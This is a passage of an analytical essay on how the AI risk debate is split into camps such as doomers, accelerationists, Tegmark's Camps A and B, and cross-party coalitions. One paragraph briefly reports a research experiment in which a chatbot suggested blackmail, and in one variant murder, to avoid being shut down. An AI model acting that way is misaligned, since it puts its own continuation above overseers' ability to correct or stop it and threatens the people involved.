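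Applying the guide to the eight people from the previous section shows this. It puts Yudkowsky and Bengio in AI safety, treats Amodei's company as a subject of dispute within that tribe, and puts Gebru and Andreessen in two others. It deliberately leaves out Narayanan and doesn't mention LeCun or Melanie Mitchell. By the same count as before, it separates 7 of the 28 pairs, one more than the two-sided label. A reporter could use it to work out who is lobbying whom in Washington, but would need another map to find the range of expert opinion.

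Justen discloses at the top that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds his employer and is "a major player in this story". He also says that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Readers can take these connections into account when he gives AI safety a thirty-year history but calls its critics "Bluesky AI", a nickname few of them would choose.

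That history is a reason to be careful about labeling people. By the labels of 2023, the young Yudkowsky was an accelerationist. Around 1998 he wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, the hoped-for moment when machines far smarter than people transform everything. In 2010 he introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon funded them.

Near the end, Justen writes, "Now you can choose your tribe. Except please don't." He says he chose "tribe" because he didn't want it to sound like a compliment. He compares commentary on AI to sports, with fans cheering when a new model disappoints or jeering when someone points out that it fits the trend. One reader proposed another tribe, Catholic ethicists, citing the Vatican's guidance on AI and a public clash between the Pope and Andreessen. The suggestion fits Justen's definition fairly well because the Vatican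 has plenty of infrastructure.

### Two camps or more in the news

The interviews Hoffman gave about *Superagency* were the most likely place for his names for the four camps to catch on. Quartz used all four in its introduction, but its first question was about how "tech doomers and tech optimists" misdescribe AI. In his answer, Hoffman grouped people who fear that AI will destroy jobs with the doomers, although his book calls them gloomers. He then placed bloomers between doomers and zoomers as the less extreme option. Together, the question and his answer reduced the four camps to two extremes and a middle.

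In *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, a 27 January Associated Press interview about Hoffman's book, Liedtke (2025) used none of the names from Hoffman's map. He contrasted Hoffman with technologists who worry about AI destroying humanity, and asked him about Hinton.

Journalists also drew their own maps. In December 2024 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, divided AI's skeptics into those who think AI is real and dangerous, including himself, and those who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton was wrong about both who the skeptics were and what they believed. Newton dropped the usual pair of labels but still ended up with two camps, and neither is a good fit for someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it works badly, for instance when an agency uses unreliable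 software to cut off people's benefits.

Three guides to the debate appeared within eleven days in September 2026. On the 15th, AFP published "Doomers and boosters: who's who in the AI wars", which eNCA and other outlets carried. The headline names two groups, but the opening sentence adds a third, describing "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". The same day, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) promised a who's who of "the global fight over the risks of AI".

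On the 26th, NPR published McQue's guide under the headline "The AI safety debate is confusing. Here's our guide to the different factions". The summary below it said the debate was not "a clash between two opposing sides". The picture showed Gebru, Amodei, Hinton, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Sacks and Bannon. Sacks and Bannon are also Justen's examples of the Tech Right and the MAGA Base, but McQue may not have read him, since anyone covering the White House would have known that the two men disagreed about AI.

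These examples show that both habits existed in the same month, but not which was more common or whether a map had influenced anyone. Counting search results wouldn't settle either question, because one AFP story can appear on dozens of sites and a search for "doomers" finds only articles that use the word. A researcher would need a fixed set of outlets, all their articles on the AI debate from before and after a map came out, and a rule for counting the camps in each article, with reprints counted once. Distinctive names would be the best clue to a map's influence. A journalist could arrive at three camps independently, but one who writes "bloomer" has probably come across Hoffman's scheme.

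Even if journalists now describe more camps, the practice might not be new. ITPro Today and Semafor published lists of four factions and five worries in April 2023, before the OpenAI crisis made the two-sided labels popular. NPR's guide could be a return to that format.

A term can also spread without keeping its original meaning. The website *Doom or Bloom* places public figures between those two words and invites visitors to map their own views. Hoffman's bloomers are cautious optimists, with the zoomers beyond them, but on this site "bloom" is simply the opposite of "doom". The site lists Ed Zitron between Kokotajlo and Hinton. If the order runs from doom to bloom, this puts Zitron, who thinks the industry is overselling weak products, among people who fear that its products will become too powerful. The site's label "Civilizational change" may mark a second axis that would separate them.

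### Tegmark's two camps

Some participants in the debate also found the old labels inadequate. Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, was often asked whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". In an October 2025 LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he argued that this question hid a split among people who see themselves as part of the AI safety community. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, for reasons such as capitalism or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it, because it could be uncontrollable, lead to tyranny or kill everyone.

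Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. Members of both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. A new statement from his institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety reported that the new statement had over 50,000 signatories. Tegmark had invited the chief executive of every leading American AI company to sign it, and none did. He also thought Camp A favored voluntary commitments, while Camp B favored binding standards like those for medicines.

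Independent evidence supports a split of this kind. Brooks and Dupuis found separate groups on X for people who want an immediate moratorium and people who want strong institutions while development continues, and Justen describes a similar division over Anthropic. But refusing to sign is a poor test of who belongs to Camp A. One person who wouldn't sign said that superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. Another had signed in 2023 and liked the condition about safety, but objected to requiring public support because many good policies have been unpopular. A third wanted to try hard for global coordination while investing in safety in case it failed, and thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own.

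In an informal poll of 39 effective altruists, about half seemed to fall between the camps, with 21% wanting a pause if a particular event occurred and 31% wanting other regulation. Another 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI and 26% wanted a pause now, which would put them in Camp B. Only 5% wanted to speed up in a safe American laboratory. The poll was small, its respondents were self-selected, and it missed the movement's large donors, who one critic thought were firmly in Camp A.

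Other readers objected to the title. One feared that naming the groups would make them more real. Another saw many confused people who happened to take different sides and could still change their minds, and argued that two incompatible strategies don't imply two groups of people. A defender answered that the post broke up a false alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who didn't. The defender wrote that when lives are at stake, you sometimes have to fight or shame people, even if that makes the discussion worse.

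*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by someone who is pessimistic about alignment and wants to stop the race, called Tegmark's framing counterproductive. The reply sorts work, rather than people, into Plan 1, which is to get countries to stop the race, and Plan 2, which is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can support both. Far more money goes to Plan 2, so an extra dollar might do more good in Plan 1, even if the donor has more hope in Plan 2. The author worried that asking people to choose a side would push sincere supporters of Plan 2 towards colleagues who mostly want the status of building superintelligence first.

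One reader replied that the plans do conflict at one point, because someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to run faster. Still, Plan 1 and Plan 2 describe the disagreement better than the two camps, because they include people who refused to sign but didn't want to race. Tegmark's version is easier to remember, and he wanted the public to know about it, but it replaces one two-sided question with another.

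### Alliances across the old line

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and for Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. Justen calls the winners a "horseshoe coalition", because Bannon, Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had campaigned on the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Unlike Thierer's horseshoe, Justen's describes the left and right of American party politics.

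The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had negotiated a compromise version with Ted Cruz. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, attacked it as a "giveaway to tech companies", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After the compromise collapsed, Blackburn and Cantwell sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium. InnovationAus' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump mega-bill* reports that Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, so Cruz must have voted to remove a measure he had tried to save.

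Few of the arguments were about extinction either. Cantwell talked about consumer protection, and Edward Markey, another sponsor, said in a statement quoted by CNN (2025) that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities". Members of the coalition could disagree about what AI was likely to do as long as they agreed that states should keep the power to regulate it. The coalition blocked a second attempt that autumn, but in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws.

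In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes talks in the same months about a quite different alliance, held at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for AI researchers, policy experts and writers. The "safetyists" would get federal safety rules for the most advanced models, and the accelerationists would get a federal law overriding the state laws they disliked. Leicht supported the deal because both groups believe AI will transform the world and want its benefits, unlike the growing number of people who are hostile to it.

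On the question of who should regulate AI, safety advocates could therefore have sided with Bannon and Sanders against Sacks, or with the accelerationists against people like Bannon and Sanders, without anyone having to change their mind about AI. Leicht thought distrust might prevent the deal, and a few weeks after the conference he cited Tegmark's superintelligence statement as one of the things that had made the distrust worse.

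By April 2026 Tegmark's institute was promoting the broader alliance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes an institute spokesman boasting that Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were "fighting for the same thing". The four had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The newspaper notes that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears.

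A stranger alliance formed on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers include Verdon, who founded e/acc, and Soares, who wrote with Yudkowsky that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Others are Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Émile Torres, the philosopher who coined an acronym with Gebru for the ideologies they see behind both doomers and accelerationists. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days later.

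The wording helps explain how they could all sign. Its opening, "Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control", is followed by the objection that the company is racing to build such AI first. A signer doesn't have to believe the warning, only that a company issuing it shouldn't race to build such AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued that AI may not be so dangerous, also signed. Five days later he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

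The statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that can mean opposite things. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Accelerationists usually complain that it uses talk of safety to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals. Soares and Verdon both signed the statement, but they would presumably take opposite sides on a strict licensing law for AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

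The coalition did affect how one journalist described the debate. Constantin couldn't report the story as a clash between doomers and accelerationists, so she listed safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, and explained the last term. Her headline, "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", named no camp. A news event that unites people from opposing sides may do more than any published map to get journalists to mention more than two camps.

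### Why the two-sided words persist

AFP's "wars" and Euronews' "fight" suggest that editors name two camps at least partly to signal a conflict. Another explanation, and a common one, is that headlines are short. "Doomers and boosters" has 20 characters, while "Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers" has 39. But an editor can write a short headline without naming any camp, as Semafor did in 2023 with "The AI factions of Silicon Valley".

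The Philadelphia Inquirer gives an example of how much a dramatic title may matter. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is one man's account, not a controlled test, and it concerns a frightening word, so it only indirectly supports the idea that conflict attracts an audience.

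Debates are another explanation, since they need two sides. The Munk Debate put LeCun and Mitchell on one team although they disagreed about how powerful AI would become. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that when he challenged Pinker to a public debate that autumn, podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host before Pinker had replied. Pinker preferred to exchange essays, and Alexander agreed that live debates are "bad for truth-seeking".

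The episode is good evidence that hosts want two opponents, but weaker evidence that debates keep these particular words in use, because Pinker would have made an odd accelerationist. He doubts the catastrophe, but he soon signed an attack on an AI company for recklessness. A live audience voting on the winner could not have recorded both views.

A third explanation, that the labels are useful to campaigners, has the best evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

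Used this way, "doomer" covers people with little in common. Kokotajlo, a prominent critic of OpenAI, sees a real risk that many people in AI safety are too cozy with the companies. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, made an episode sponsored by ControlAI, but he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us and has also interviewed critics of AI hype. The label lets an opponent dismiss both men at once, though answering them would take two separate arguments.

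Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the recent attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston, a campaigner who signed the statement against Anthropic, acknowledges that well-funded groups on his own side are also trying hard to reach the public. Merve Hickok, whose nonprofit promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field. She said that policymakers now see AI safety as something to embrace or push back against, and that AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

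Even critics of the two-sided labels help keep them in use. In January 2024, Prospect described the OpenAI crisis as a dispute between doomers and accelerationists, then argued that both camps were too confident about the distant future and that biased systems deserved more attention. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote Bender and Hanna's book, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. They want readers to reject both sides, but they have to use the two names to make that case. They also complain in their newsletter about "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", which they treat as a sign that doomerism is spreading.
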